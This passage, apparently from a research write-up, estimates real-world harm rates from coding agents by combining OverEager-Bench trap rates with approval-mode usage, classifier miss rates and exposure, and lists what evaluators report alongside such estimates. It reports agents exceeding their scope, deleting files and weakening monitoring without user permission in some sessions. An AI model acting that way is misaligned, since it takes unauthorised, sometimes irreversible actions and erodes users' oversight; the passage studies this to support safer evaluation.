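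That 36% is probably too high for ordinary work. All but two of the 51 edits came from tasks about deleting stored files, where the agent often couldn't find the expected command and edited a list of the files instead.

### Applying the fractions to a benchmark

The OverEager-Bench result for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 best matches these usage figures. Qu and colleagues found that 27.7% of its runs tripped a trap (95% interval 24.1% to 32.8%). Multiplying that rate by $R$ gives the following estimates.

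| Settings in use | $R$ | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% bypass, 75% manual, approval stops everything | 0.25 | 6.9% |
| 25% bypass, 75% manual, $p = 0.403$ | 0.55 | 15.3% |
| 25% bypass, 75% manual, $p = 0.864$ | 0.90 | 24.9% |
| Invented mix, classifier misses 11% | 0.41 | 11.3% |
| Invented mix, classifier misses 81% | 0.86 | 23.9% |

The 27.7% may be wrong, because some of the other published results for this pairing are inconsistent with each other. The main-run rate of 12.8% for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 looks more reliable, because repeats with two other random seeds gave 11.4% and 12.4%. Using it instead would cut every estimate in the table by a little more than half.

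Every scenario in the benchmark contains traps by design, so none of these percentages is a share of real sessions. The 24.9% applies to sessions that offer a similar opportunity to overstep, and nobody knows how common those are.

The multiplication also mixes units. The benchmark counts runs, but the studies of people and classifiers count individual actions. If a run contains $k$ harmful actions and each independently has a chance $p$ of going ahead, then the chance that at least one does is

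$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In Ji and colleagues' 32 tasks about deleting stored files, the agent attempted 84 unsafe actions, or 2.6 per task. If each run included three harmful actions, a classifier that misses 11% of them would let at least one through in 30% of runs. That would raise the estimate for the invented mix from 0.41 to 0.54.

The approval rate in Yan's results also depends on whether it is counted by action or by participant. Participants who had written their own rules approved 67% of the overreach actions that came up in prompts, and 33 of the 35 participants (94%) approved at least one.

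Treating the actions as independent could overstate the problem, because several traps can depend on a single decision. In one scenario, Claude Code deleted every file in a directory and tripped three traps. If it used one command, a user would have had one chance to refuse all three deletions.

### How exposure changes the result

The table multiplies two of the estimates above by invented values for exposure, assuming that it is the same under every setting.

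| Exposure | Harmful sessions per 100,000, 25% bypass and 75% manual ($p = 0.864$) | Harmful sessions per 100,000, invented mix (classifier misses 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | 11 |
| 1% | 249 | 113 |
| 10% | 2,490 | 1,130 |

In a study of its API, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call independently had that chance, about 15% of sessions with 20 calls would include an irreversible action, as would 80% of sessions with 200 calls. These figures hint at exposure but don't provide a usable value for it, because most such emails are presumably what the user wanted, and some overeager changes are easy to undo.

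Rates of misbehavior in real sessions are more informative, because exposure can't be lower than the rate at which the harm happens. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. The term covers weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, which resembles some of OverEager-Bench's scenarios. Tang and colleagues found a higher rate of agents exceeding their scope, about eight episodes per 100 sessions.

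These figures suggest that an exposure of 0.1% is much too low for overstepping in general. The 24.9% estimate would need an exposure of about 8% to match the 1.9%. Neither study can establish the actual exposure, though, because both count different behavior than the benchmark does. For a specific disaster, such as losing the only copy of production credentials, even 0.1% might be too high.

### Which inputs matter most

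The baseline for comparing the inputs uses the invented mix, a classifier that misses 11%, the 27.7% benchmark rate and 1% exposure, which gives 113 harmful sessions per 100,000. The table changes one input at a time. When the bypass share changes, manual approval stays at 10% of sessions and classifier review covers the rest.

| Input | Range | Harmful sessions per 100,000 | High result divided by low |
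|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.1% to 10% (invented) | 11 to 1,130 | 100 |
| Sandbox harm rate | 11.8% to 27.7%, the range across three models in Claude Code | 48 to 113 | 2.3 |
| Risk of tasks in bypass sessions | Half to twice the benchmark's (invented) | 78 to 182 | 2.3 |
| Classifier's pass-through fraction | 0.11 to 0.81 | 113 to 239 | 2.1 |
| Bypass share | 12.5% to 40% | 82 to 150 | 1.8 |
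| Harmful actions per harmful run | 1 to 3 | 113 to 150 | 1.3 |
| Manual pass-through fraction | 0.403 to 0.864 | 100 to 113 | 1.1 |

Exposure ranks first by a wide margin, and would still rank first if its range were only 1% to 10%. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested chatbots on teenagers' mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated 46,200 monthly interactions of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because ChatGPT has far more users.

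The sandbox harm rate and the riskiness of bypass sessions contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the estimate. An evaluator can largely settle the harm rate by testing the exact product and model, but still has to decide what counts as harm. Counting only critical traps would lower the rate for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 from 12.8% to 7.4%. Only vendors have the data needed to determine how risky bypass sessions are.

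The ranking of the remaining inputs depends on which settings people use. The manual pass-through fraction ranks last here because so few sessions in the invented mix use manual approval. Before auto mode, when most sessions outside bypass mode used manual approval, varying the fraction over the same range moved the estimate from 0.55 to 0.90, a factor of 1.6.

An evaluator without a figure for exposure can still report $R$ if exposure is the same under every setting. An estimate of how much harm the approval settings prevent is easier to defend than an estimate of the rate of harm per session.

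### What to report with an estimate

Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion", not a probability, because it describes only the prompts in the test. They also found that just 34% of 210 safety benchmarks specified which risks they left out. A reweighted estimate needs even more explanation, since it borrows numbers from several sources. An evaluator should report at least these details beside it:

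- the product, model and versions tested, with the date, the system prompt, the random seeds and the approval setting
- what counted as harm, how often the scoring raised false alarms, and the rate for serious harm alone
- the harm rate with approval off, the number of runs and the margin of error
- each usage share with its source, date and unit, and a clear label on any share the evaluator assumed
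- each pass-through fraction, the kind of harmful action behind it, and whether it includes actions that never reach a person or classifier
- the unit of every rate, and how the evaluator converted between actions and runs
- the range used for exposure, or a statement that the estimate applies only to sessions where harm is possible
- how the result changes if people do riskier or safer work under some settings than others
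- what the estimate leaves out, such as unattended runs or prompt injection

Demirkiran and Ernstberger similarly advise researchers who make claims about whole tasks or interactions to report results per task or interaction as well as per step. For a coding agent, that means reporting both the share of runs that ended in harm and the share of harmful commands that were stopped.

The evaluator should also publish the inputs in a form that lets others replace them. Readers could then update the estimate without rerunning the benchmark when Anthropic releases a new bypass share or someone measures how often developers approve unsafe actions on ambiguous requests.
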